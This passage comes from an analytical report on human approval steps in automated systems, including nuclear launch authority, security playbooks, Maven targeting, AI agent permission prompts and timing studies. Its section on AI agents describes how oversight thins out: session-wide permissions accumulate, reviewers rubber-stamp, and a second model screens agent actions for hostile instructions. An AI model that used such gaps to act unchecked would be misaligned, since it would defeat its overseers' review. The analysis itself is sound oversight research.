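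These officers release the missiles but do not review the decision. The message gives them an option and a time but no reasons, and they do not see a list of targets. They check whether the order is genuine, which should stop a forged message or a rogue officer but cannot stop a genuine order based on a mistake. Military law obliges officers to refuse a clearly illegal order, but a coded message gives them little to judge by. At least five people may take part between the briefcase and the launch, and only the president is in a position to ask whether launching is right.

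The president has very little time to decide under attack warning. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the continental United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Before the silos are hit, satellites and radars have to detect the launch, officers have to assess it and reach the president, and the president's launch order has to take effect, which takes several minutes. Published estimates of the time left for the president to decide are usually about ten minutes or less. The summary in the briefcase helps the president choose in that time, but it doesn't help establish whether the warning is real, and warning systems have raised false alarms.

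This is a consent design because no launch order goes out if the president does not answer. If the president waits, incoming warheads may destroy missiles still in their silos, but submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. Releasing in error would start a nuclear war, and nobody can recall a missile in flight. The break-even calculation for a release step would therefore favor waiting for anyone with real doubt about the warning. However, an enemy who expected the president to wait might be more tempted to strike.

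### Security playbooks

The software that isolated the laptop followed a playbook written by the company's own staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes playbooks as combining an incident response plan with a business continuity plan. SIEM, or security information and event management, is software that collects logs and raises alerts. The guidance's examples of automated responses include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. A notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, presents the document as joint work with the Australian agency and other partners.

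The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance puts much of the human judgment at the design stage. Security staff decide which parts of a response to automate, engineers build the automation, developers assess how it could affect the organization's own products, and lawyers or compliance staff look for legal consequences. The directorate warns that badly configured software may mistake ordinary behavior for an attack and cut people off. It therefore considers SOAR unsuitable for most organizations that have no experienced security team or have only just begun collecting logs centrally.

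An approval step puts a second human judgment into the playbook while it runs. The following invented playbook deals with a possible stolen password:

1. The SIEM software finds that one account signed in from two distant countries within an hour, and the playbook starts.
2. The playbook looks up the account's owner and recent sign-ins. If one of the addresses belongs to the company's own remote-access service, it closes the alert.
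3. Otherwise it prepares the commands that end the account's sessions and disable its password.
4. It pauses and sends the analyst on duty a message with the owner's name, both locations, the times and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject".
5. If she approves, it runs the commands and opens a ticket for the help desk. If she rejects, it asks for a reason and closes the alert.
6. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, it follows whichever branch the playbook's author chose.

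The last step determines whether this is a consent design or a veto design. It remains a consent design if the author tells the playbook to page another analyst or drop the proposal. Telling it to run the commands anyway makes it a veto design with a 15-minute window. The analyst may not know which one she is working under.

In step 2, the playbook makes a decision that no human releases. If an intruder signs in through the company's remote-access service with stolen login details, the playbook closes the alert and the analyst never sees a proposal. Her catch rate is measured only on wrong proposals, so it could be perfect even while intruders get in through cases the playbook decides on its own.

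Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects company computers, investigates alerts automatically and proposes fixes, such as quarantining a suspicious file. An administrator chooses one of five automation levels for each group of machines. The highest level carries out fixes for malicious items without a release, and the lowest turns the automated response off. The three levels in between stage some or all fixes for a reviewer to release. One requires a release for every fix, another only for fixes outside temporary folders such as the downloads folder, and the most permissive of the three only for fixes in the operating system's core folders.

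The system uses a file's location to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Quarantining the wrong download wastes a few minutes, while quarantining the wrong system file may stop the computer from working. The rule is crude, since an irreplaceable spreadsheet may sit in the downloads folder, but it doesn't require estimating how likely the software is to be wrong. Staged fixes wait in a list of pending actions, and an analyst can restore a quarantined file afterwards. In 2020 Microsoft made the highest automation level the default for new customers. That is reasonable if mistakes are rare and easy to undo, and Microsoft is better placed than its customers to know whether they are.

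### Maven, and a missile in the cockpit

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US Defense Department's main software for finding and striking targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on the department's public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documentation and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to reconstruct how people use the system.

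The system first combines data from many sensors and databases, 179 in US Central Command's 2024 deployment. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm or correct the labels. A user then selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through the sensors.

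Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. CSIS also reports large gains in speed and staffing. Much of the work that disappeared was copying, but each handover also put the detection in front of another person who might have noticed something odd about it.

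In Maven as demonstrated, the user makes four decisions: accepting a label, picking a target, picking a weapon and giving the order. The laptop analyst made one, so Maven is not quite a one-click release. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the choice of weapon falls between a short list and a recommendation, because the software ranks several options. Language models could take over more of the choosing. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they can help analysts develop possible courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, a user asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window.

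CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The workflow shows that analysts can validate labels quickly, but validation would be just as quick if they confirmed every label without looking. Supporting the claim about rigor and judgment requires evidence of how often analysts reject wrong labels.

A Palantir representative described a shorter chain to the defense publisher Janes on 1 May 2026, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In the representative's example, the Palantir Platform, the software behind Maven, sends a target message over Link 16, a military radio data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot would then only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Rozouvan also reports trials in which a soldier on the ground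 approved target information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defense business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting within the law.

In that chain, one person approves the target and the pilot fires. The approver may assume that the pilot will look before firing, while the pilot may assume that somebody has already vetted any target that arrives in the aircraft's computer. A pilot whose sensors show the target clearly has independent evidence, but one firing from far away may have only the message. That pilot is in a similar position to the missile crews, who can confirm that an order is genuine but not that it is right. The example comes from Palantir, the seller, so it is evidence of what the company offers air forces and much weaker evidence of what they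 do.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as editing files or sending messages, stage many small actions, whereas a battery stages one large one. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, mainly through their makers' documentation and public incident reports. They found that 15 pause while running to ask a person for approval. The prompts differ in how much one answer covers.

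Most of the 15 ask about a single command or call. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the software stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. The user normally sees the raw text of the command, which a programmer can judge but most other people cannot. Wang and colleagues describe prompts in ChatGPT and the agent Manus that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. They also say that a single request to Claude Code to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts.

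Other agents ask the user to approve a whole plan. Devin, a programming agent made by Cognition, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which it reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the user's code until the user approves. The user can approve and let the agent carry on in what Anthropic calls auto mode, approve but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. Choosing auto mode also changes the permissions for everything the agent does next, and even a user who has read the plan carefully has not seen the commands that will carry it out.

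In the terminal version, a user can approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that it approves the plan when the approval prompt is open.

A *session-wide permission* covers a class of later actions until the session ends, and some systems let the user make it permanent. A user typically grants it by choosing "always allow" on a prompt about one command. This is a pre-authorized action, but the user approves it in the middle of other work after seeing a single example, whereas the head of security considers what a rule covers before signing it. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions accumulate because systems make it easy to widen what an agent may do and seldom help to narrow it. Of the systems they studied, only Cursor and OpenClaw offered any support for narrowing.

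Their survey also found that the most informative displays, such as a side-by-side view of file changes or a written plan, accompany the less common kinds of prompt, while the most common prompt, about a single command, usually shows one line of code. Some systems let the reviewer do more than accept or refuse. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit an action's details before releasing it, which is useful when a proposal is nearly right.

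Several designs match the form of approval to the kind of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers. Routine and reversible actions, such as a web search, run without asking. Medium-risk actions notify the user and allow a short window, for example 30 seconds, to cancel. Risky, costly or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The middle tier is a veto design, and 30 seconds is long enough only if the user is already looking at the screen.

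The same guide suggests that a system could learn to stop asking about certain actions, such as web searches, if the user has always approved them. That works if the user approved the searches because they were harmless. But a user who approves everything without reading produces the same record, so the system would ask about fewer and fewer actions. Such a system would need seeded tests before it dropped a prompt.

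*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) reports the rules of a working system in which agents help scientists run large computations. Agents can read files and logs, and edit files in the user's own project and data folders, without approval. Submitting a computation always needs a release, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. So does writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because that folder holds the agent's own settings, and an unnoticed edit there could change what the agent may do without asking. Designers can easily overlook this risk when they sort actions by how much damage they do directly.

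The details of a proposed action could change between the reviewer reading it and the system running it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, addresses this by saving the whole call when the approval step begins, including the tool, its settings, the records it refers to and a risk assessment. The approver decides on that saved copy. If they approve it, the system resumes from the same point with the same settings, and if they reject it, the agent receives their reasons. The agent can work on other tasks while it waits.

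Saving the call guarantees that the reviewer releases what she saw, but the action may no longer make sense by then. If an agent proposes on Monday to pay an invoice and the reviewer gets to it on Thursday, the supplier may have cancelled the invoice, and the agent's other tasks may have changed the accounts. The staff who plan for on-call targets have to check again at the time of the strike for the same reason. An approval system could likewise check the facts behind a saved proposal just before running it and return it to the reviewer if any have changed.

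Some agents now ask people fewer questions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile instructions the agent has read. According to Anthropic, recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode. Users can still write rules that force a prompt for particular actions. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. When Wang and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026, they found no production system that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and they took this as evidence that human participation was indispensable. The spread of auto mode weakens that argument, but not their other one, that a model cannot know preferences the user never expressed.

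Claude Code can also run with nobody at the keyboard. When a script starts it in manual mode, it denies any call that needs approval unless the user has approved it beforehand through a rule or a program that answers on the user's behalf. In a separate mode for runs without prompts, calls that would need an answer also fail, according to Anthropic. In auto mode, where a model reviews actions, Claude Code denies an action if the server that should check it returns no verdict. In each case, a missing answer leaves some work unfinished rather than letting the action run.

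### The designs side by side

In the table, "time available" means how long reviewers have before an answer stops being useful or the system stops waiting for one. They may take much less time. The playbook entries follow the invented example.

| Design | What is staged | What the reviewer sees | Time available | Can the action be undone? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery, "at my command" | Loaded and aimed guns | The target, and the report "ready" | Until the target moves or the mission ends | No | The guns hold fire |
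| Priority target | Guns aimed between missions, ammunition at hand | The target | Often short, if the enemy is close | No | The guns stay aimed at it between missions |
| On-call target | Weapon, estimate of civilian harm, legal advice | New sensor reports to compare with the plan | While the target can still be found | No | No strike |
| Silo missiles: the president | Options, weapons, targets, order format | A summary of options and the warning assessment | About ten minutes or less under attack warning | No | No launch, and missiles in silos may be lost |
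| Silo missiles: a launch crew | Missiles ready to fire, and a coded order | The order and the codes that authenticate it | Minutes | No | Other crews can still launch |
| Playbook with approval | Commands that revoke an account's access | Owner, locations and times of sign-ins | 15 minutes | Yes, with some disruption | Whatever the author chose: ask again, drop it or run it |
| Defender for Endpoint, middle levels | A fix, such as quarantining a file | The file and the software's findings | No short deadline | Usually, for a quarantined file | The fix stays pending |
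| Maven, as demonstrated | Labeled detections and ranked weapons | Sensor images and a comparison of weapons | While the target stays in reach | No | No strike |
| Palantir's cockpit example | A target in the aircraft's fire control computer | The message, plus any view from the aircraft's sensors | While the target stays in range | No | No missile |
| AI agent: single command | One command | Usually its raw text | Usually open | Depends on the command | The agent waits, or the call fails in an unattended run |
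| AI agent: whole plan | A sequence of steps | A written plan | Usually open | Depends on the steps | No edits to the code |
| AI agent: notice with a cancellation window | One medium-risk action | A notification | For example, 30 seconds | Within the window, and sometimes later | The action runs |
| AI agent: session-wide permission | Nothing yet, only a class of future actions | One example from the class | None for the later actions | Depends on the action | The later actions run unasked |

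## How much time pilots and exercises measured

Learning how long reviewers actually take, as opposed to how long a manual allows, requires timing real people. The most useful trial of this kind ran from April to September 2018. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US government, ran it with the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms warn one another about attacks. It tested Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), APL's framework for automating security work. Frick (2018), in *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results*, reports separate times for preparing a response and for finishing it with a person's approval, which most trials combine or omit.

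### The bank pilot

The pilot covered indicators of compromise, which are traces that point to an attack, such as the internet address of a criminal's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. When one firm finds an indicator, FS-ISAC shares it so that others can block it. In the manual process, people at FS-ISAC scored and published each indicator, and analysts at the receiving firms then had to decide what to do about it.

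APL automated parts of the work of sharing indicators and responding to them. At FS-ISAC, software took indicators from members' emails, scored each one from 0 (known to be harmless) to 3 (confirmed by several sources), and published it without human involvement. At three financial institutions, other software received the indicators and prepared a response. In the generic version of this workflow, the software compared the indicator with the firm's own lists of trusted and blocked addresses, looked up its reputation, searched 30 days of logs for any machine that had connected to it, and opened a ticket with the findings. An analyst read the ticket and chose a course of action, and the software then blocked the address and closed the ticket.

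One option for the institutions was to automatically block any indicator that no machine on the network had contacted, since blocking it would disturb nobody. But in the process Frick timed, a person had to approve and close out every indicator.

| Step | Manual process | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Score and publish the indicator | 5 h 49 min | 1 min |
| Begin a response | 4 h | 3.03 min |
| Remediate and close the ticket | 10 min | 3 h 3.3 min |
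| Total | 9 h 59 min | 3 h 7.3 min |

The total time fell by about 69%, but the last step took 18 times as long as before. Frick attributes the slower last step to the approvals, which left indicators in a queue for about three hours on average, nearly all of the pilot's total time. If analysts had finished the last step in the old 10 minutes, the whole process would have taken 14 minutes.

Under the manual process, an indicator presumably also spent most of the four hours in the second row waiting for an analyst. In the pilot, the software started work at once, so the wait moved to the third row. If that is right, pre-staging cut the wait for a person from about four hours to about three, and the software's speed had little effect on the remaining wait.

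Most of the saving came from automatic scoring at FS-ISAC, which nobody had to release and which saved 5 hours and 48 minutes. Inside the institutions, the time from receiving an indicator to closing its ticket fell by about a quarter, from 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes. Frick points out that the pilot finished with an indicator roughly three hours before the manual process would have delivered it. The banks gained that time because the warning reached them faster. An institution that already received indicators quickly could expect a saving closer to a quarter.

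The figures are rough. Frick gives the two scoring times as medians on one slide and as averages in the table of totals, and medians and averages can't be properly added together. He doesn't report how many indicators each analyst had to handle or how long a review took once someone opened the ticket, so it is impossible to tell whether the banks had too few analysts or the analysts left these tickets until they had finished more urgent work. He also doesn't report the number of rejections, so the pilot provides no evidence about checking.

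Frick lists people "in more loops" among the first things to fail as a process grows. He advises building automation so that an organization can easily remove the human step as it becomes more comfortable. A seeded test would be a better basis for that decision than comfort.

Johns Hopkins APL also published much faster times before the pilot. Its press release *APL, FS-ISAC Operationalize the Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense Framework* reports that investigation and response time fell from 11 hours to 10 minutes, with some pre-approved responses down to one second. The release also claims that the framework increased capacity, letting a team that had handled 65 events a day process up to 95 automatically "at the same time".

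The one-second responses are pre-authorized actions. The 10-minute figure is less clear, because APL doesn't say which events it timed, how many there were, or whether a person approved anything within the 10 minutes. It may describe a process in which nobody had to wait for an approver, but this is a guess based on the bank pilot, which would have taken a similar 14 minutes without its queue.

In 2020 Johns Hopkins APL repeated the figures of 11 hours, 10 minutes and one second when it announced a new pilot with four US states, with Frick as the lead investigator. By then it had also measured a process in which a person approved each item, which took three hours. APL had developed the framework and wanted it to spread, so it had a reason to prefer the faster figures. That makes its three-hour measurement more believable.

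### Analysts with and without SOAR tools

The US Navy was deciding whether to buy SOAR software, so it paid for a competition among vendors with a prize of $750,000. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the final round, for which it built a simulated company network of about 50 virtual machines with real attacks to find. Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022) report in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* that 24 people worked through the same kinds of security investigation with and without six commercial tools. Twenty-one were Navy analysts from four operations centers, and three came from the laboratory.

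Four of the six SOAR tools clearly shortened investigations on average, and the other two were about as fast as working without one. The largest saving Bridges and colleagues describe was in malware triage, the first sorting of a suspicious file, which typically took about 15 minutes without a tool and became almost instantaneous with one. Without a tool, the analyst fetched the file from the software that had quarantined it, submitted it to VirusTotal, a website that rates files, and marked it benign, suspicious or malicious according to the score. She then told the quarantine software what to do with the file and, if it looked suspicious, opened a ticket for a more senior analyst.

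This saving is larger than a release step would normally allow. The score determined the answer, so the tools could run the whole chain, which eliminated both the analyst's decision and her 15 minutes of work. Two other tasks, tracing an intrusion alert and writing a report on a suspicious machine, took about an hour or more without a tool and required more judgment. Bridges and colleagues report normalized scores instead of minutes for those tasks, so the size of the saving is unclear.

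The Oak Ridge measurements also started only when the analyst opened the investigation, so they left out the wait that took up most of the time in the bank pilot. A security manager who read only the Oak Ridge results might expect a 15-minute job to take seconds, then find that it takes three hours because each result waits in an approval queue.

Analysts worked faster with the tools, but the tickets recording their investigations were worse with all six than when they followed the written procedure by hand. The researchers graded each ticket for accuracy and completeness against a model answer. The tickets were worse partly because the tools malfunctioned, filling in a field for one investigation and leaving it empty for the next. Bridges and colleagues also suspect that analysts trusted the automatic entries. A half-filled ticket looks finished, so missing entries are easy to overlook.

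Before the test, participants named automation as the feature they most wanted. Afterwards, several worried about having too much of it, and one asked for a double check in case of an automation error, saying "We need to review tickets before closing it out." Their opinions were otherwise a weak guide to performance, since they tended to prefer the tools they did slightly worse with.

The researchers also cut the internet connection and let each of the six tools run its malware playbook. One tool finished and warned which lookups had failed, three stalled partway, and one, which ran in the cloud, never started. The sixth ran to the end and produced a wrong result. That is worse than a stall for an analyst who approves prepared work, because the result would look ready to approve, whereas after a stall she knows she has to do the job herself.

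The study was small, most participants tried only two or three tools, and the makers had 13 working days to prepare software that a company would normally adjust over months. Better configuration would probably improve the tickets, but it might also give analysts less reason to look at them closely.

### Staff, volume and approvals per hour

The best-known figures for speed come from military targeting, but they are harder to interpret because most don't measure time. One comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises held by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises quoted by CSIS, the corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell that hunted fleeting targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

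This claim compares the number of people needed for equal performance, so it cannot show that any target was approved sooner. It also compares an exercise with a war. The 20 people in the exercise had no real aircraft to lose and no real civilians to hit, and both risks can slow down the person who approves. With so few people, each also has more proposals to judge.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in early 2024 that a targeting officer in the corps could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. This is the figure closest to the act of release, but it is the officer's own upper estimate, not a timed result.

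In theory, approvals at that speed would nearly eliminate the queue. If a reviewer receives 27 proposals an hour, clearing 80 an hour instead of 30 would cut the mean wait from 18 minutes to about 23 seconds.

The officer may have saved the other 75 seconds because Maven gathered on one screen what he previously had to look up, in which case he checks as much as before and types less. Or he may check less. The approval rate is compatible with both explanations, and it doesn't show how many of the 80 were wrong or how many he turned down. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) cites an officer in Manson's book who describes agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus also notes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time when special operators first used them in Somalia. The models have improved since then, but at that error rate,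 an officer who approved 80 detections an hour without checking them would approve more than 40 wrong ones.

Other figures are target counts. Kraus reports that during the defense of Ukraine, the corps passed along 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* says the attack was nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. These baselines are hard to reconcile, because the first implies a limit of about 100 targets a day before Maven and the second implies that US forces struck more than 500 in a day in 2003.

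Opening strikes are also a poor test of release speed. Planners usually draw up the target list for the first day of a war well in advance, and the number of targets struck depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach. Even if approval took a week, a force could still carry out 1,000 strikes on the first day if approval was finished beforehand.

Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military connected language models to it and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS, also citing Manson, reports that an anonymous official said language models make targeting five times as fast. These claims differ, because a system can process five times as many targets a day by working on more at once, with each one taking as long as before.

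It is unclear what "process" means here, but if a person had to approve every one of those targets, 1,000 targets would take 12.5 hours of an officer's work at 80 an hour, and 5,000 would take 62.5. At the older rate of 30 an hour, 5,000 would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. An army that wants the higher volume must add reviewers, shorten each review, or let some targets go through unreviewed. According to GZERO Media's summary, Manson thinks the process behind a commander's decision now moves so fast that the ability to verify it "is quietly eroding".

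Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with detected targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. That is a large gain when the target moves. The time is saved before anyone has a proposal to approve, so the gain is comparable to that from automatic scoring at FS-ISAC.

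### Plans drafted by machine

The US Air Force came closer to a controlled comparison in 2025 with three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers, mostly from industry, sat with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat, and built tools for them within a couple of weeks.

In the first experiment, battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes the project's leader, Colonel Christopher Cannon, as saying that the team's average decision time fell seven-fold and that the machines made about as many errors as people did. This is the most relevant of the DASH results because the time covers people and software deciding together.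 Some of the gain may come from practice, since the battle managers always used the new software second, on a very similar problem.

The second experiment concerned the choice of weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options as people produced alone, and accuracy on par with theirs. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of the software's plans would have worked. The widely repeated "400 times faster" figure comes from these numbers and compares the time per plan. The wait for a first set of plans shrank by a factor of 120.

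None of these measurements covers the time needed to reach a decision. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A commander who spent one minute on each would need five hours for a single problem, whereas the staff took 16 minutes to produce three plans. In practice, software would have to rank the 300 and show the commander a few, so the ranking would largely determine the choice. The same announcement mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have been valid more than 90% of the time with one adjustment. A commander who relied on it that day would have received about three invalid recommendations in every ten.

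Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software in the third experiment drafted complex courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best machine solutions were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for the human ones. This compares the best machines with typical people, and Henley does not give a figure for the average tool or say who judged viability. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts that with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

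Subtle errors matter most at a release step, because a hurried reviewer will catch an absurd plan but miss one that is slightly wrong. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Someone still had to supply the other 20%, and the under-a-minute figure does not include that time.

The table sorts these results by what each one measured.

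| Result | Compared with | What it measures | Does it include waiting for a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pilot: 3 h 7 min | 9 h 59 min | Time from submitting an indicator to closing the ticket | Yes, about 3 h |
| APL press release: 10 min | 11 h | Investigation and response, method unpublished | Unclear |
| Oak Ridge malware triage: almost nothing | About 15 min | Work on a case already open | No |
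| Scarlet Dragon: about 20 staff | More than 2,000 | Staffing | No |
| Targeting officer: up to 80 approvals an hour | 30 | Review speed, by his own estimate | No |
| Iran, first day: more than 1,000 targets | Disputed | Volume of strikes | No |
| Maven with language models: 5,000 targets a day | About 1,000 | Volume of processing | No |
| DASH 1: a seventh of the decision time | Same teams without the tools | Time to decide in a simulation | No queue, but people did decide |
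| DASH 2: 10 plans in about 8 s | 3 plans in about 16 min | Drafting | No |
| DASH 3: under 1 min | About 19 min | Drafting | No |

Only the bank pilot timed the wait for a person and published the result. It found that the wait was almost the whole delay.

### How fast attackers move

Whether three hours is too slow depends on what the attacker does in the meantime. Three security companies published figures on this in early 2026, all from intrusions they had worked on.

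CrowdStrike (2026) measures *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. For criminal groups, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave within four minutes. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, gives 72 minutes from entry to data theft "in the fastest cases". The company's release, carried by KBI Media as *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), gives this figure for the fastest 25% of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. In a simulated attack with AI assistance, entry to data theft took 25 minutes, according to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*.

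In many criminal operations, one group breaks in and hands the access to another, which then steals data or demands a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Attackers achieved this by pre-staging. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in, so the second group has everything ready when it connects. This removed the wait while somebody arranged the sale, and the banks in the APL pilot kept a similar wait.

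Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. After a 22-second hand-off, the second group still has to use its access before it can do damage. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent and cleaning up before that group acts.

The banks' three hours was too slow for these attacks. An intruder moving at the average breakout time would have reached a second machine long before an analyst approved anything, and the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' intruders would have already stolen the data. The manual process took ten hours, so the 69% improvement would not have changed the outcome in those cases. Without its queue, the pilot would have taken 14 minutes, which is fast enough to get ahead of both kinds of intruder but not the fastest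 attackers on record.

The comparison is loose, because the pilot's clock started when a firm reported an indicator, not when an intruder entered, and many of the blocked addresses may never have touched the bank in question. The invented laptop case fits better. Its analyst takes eight minutes from alert to isolation, well under the 29-minute average. If she were on a busier team and received 27 proposals an hour, the queue formula gives her a 77% chance of finishing any one of them within 29 minutes. She cannot beat a 27-second breakout at any workload. Only a rule approved in advance could, and only if the software detected the intruder almost at once.

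Detection is often the bigger problem. Kutscher also reports that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. After a delay that long, shortening the release from three hours to three seconds hardly matters. Palo Alto Networks adds that in many of its cases the logs already contained the evidence, but the victims had to piece it together from separate systems. Software that gathers evidence would help there, even without an approval button.

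The samples are also biased, because companies call in incident responders mainly when their defenses have failed, and defenses are more likely to fail against quick attackers. Intruders whom an analyst stopped within ten minutes seldom become a case for Mandiant or Palo Alto Networks, so the reported speeds may be faster than those of attackers in general. CrowdStrike (2026) published a second report in August, which describes China-linked groups exploiting critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), that edition is the first to count automated attacks, while earlier ones counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. Any acceleration between editions may therefore come partly from the new way of counting.

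All three companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they benefit commercially when attackers get faster. CrowdStrike concludes that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win", and Palo Alto Networks recommends using AI to contain threats "at machine speed". Both also attribute much of the acceleration to attackers' use of AI. Kutscher, whose company also sells AI-powered defense, writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still stem from ordinary human and systemic failures. His statement deserves more weight because it does not help sell the product. So does Palo Alto Networks' admission that most of the breaches it investigated succeeded because of preventable gaps.

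Smaller sellers go further. WBOC's *72-Minute Attack Window*, a promotional article for a security firm called ITRADE Innovations, treats the time from the fastest quarter of one company's cases as a general deadline and recommends containment that works "without human approval delays". The 72-minute figure doesn't support that advice, because a reviewer who releases a proposal within ten minutes leaves an hour to spare, provided the software detected the intruder promptly. The figure is a good argument against a three-hour queue, but a company can also shorten the queue by hiring a second reviewer or sending the first one fewer proposals.

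## Controlled experiments on whether people check before they release

A ten-minute release is useful only if the reviewer still stops wrong proposals. Organizations can seldom measure this in their own queues, but experimenters can, because they plant the errors and count how many a reviewer catches.

### Pilots and proposed clearances

Airliners follow *clearances*, which are instructions from air traffic control about route, altitude and speed. Traditionally, a controller reads the clearance over the radio and a pilot types it into the flight management computer. With a digital connection called data link, the clearance arrives as a message, and some designs let the pilot load it into the computer by pushing a button. The aircraft does not act on the clearance until the pilot accepts it, so this is a consent design with a one-click release.

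*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots notice problems in what they accept. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots should have refused or corrected.

Some conflicts were *goal conflicts*, in which the clearance itself is wrong. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define these as clearances that break another constraint on the flight or are impossible, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Others were *implementation conflicts*, in which the clearance is sound but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does it in an unexpected way.

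The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. Some flight management computers delete all the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot changes the landing runway, because a new runway often means an approach from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to respect those limits, and pilots often don't notice that the limits are gone.

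Olson explains this by how pilots monitor highly automated aircraft. They look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they have no reason to look where an unexpected change would show. A security analyst would have the same difficulty if the "Isolate" button also reset the owner's password. She could carefully check the laptop's name, the owner and the server and still approve a reset she didn't know about. Olson and Sarter therefore blame poor feedback from the system, and how hard it is for pilots to predict its behavior, more than inattention.

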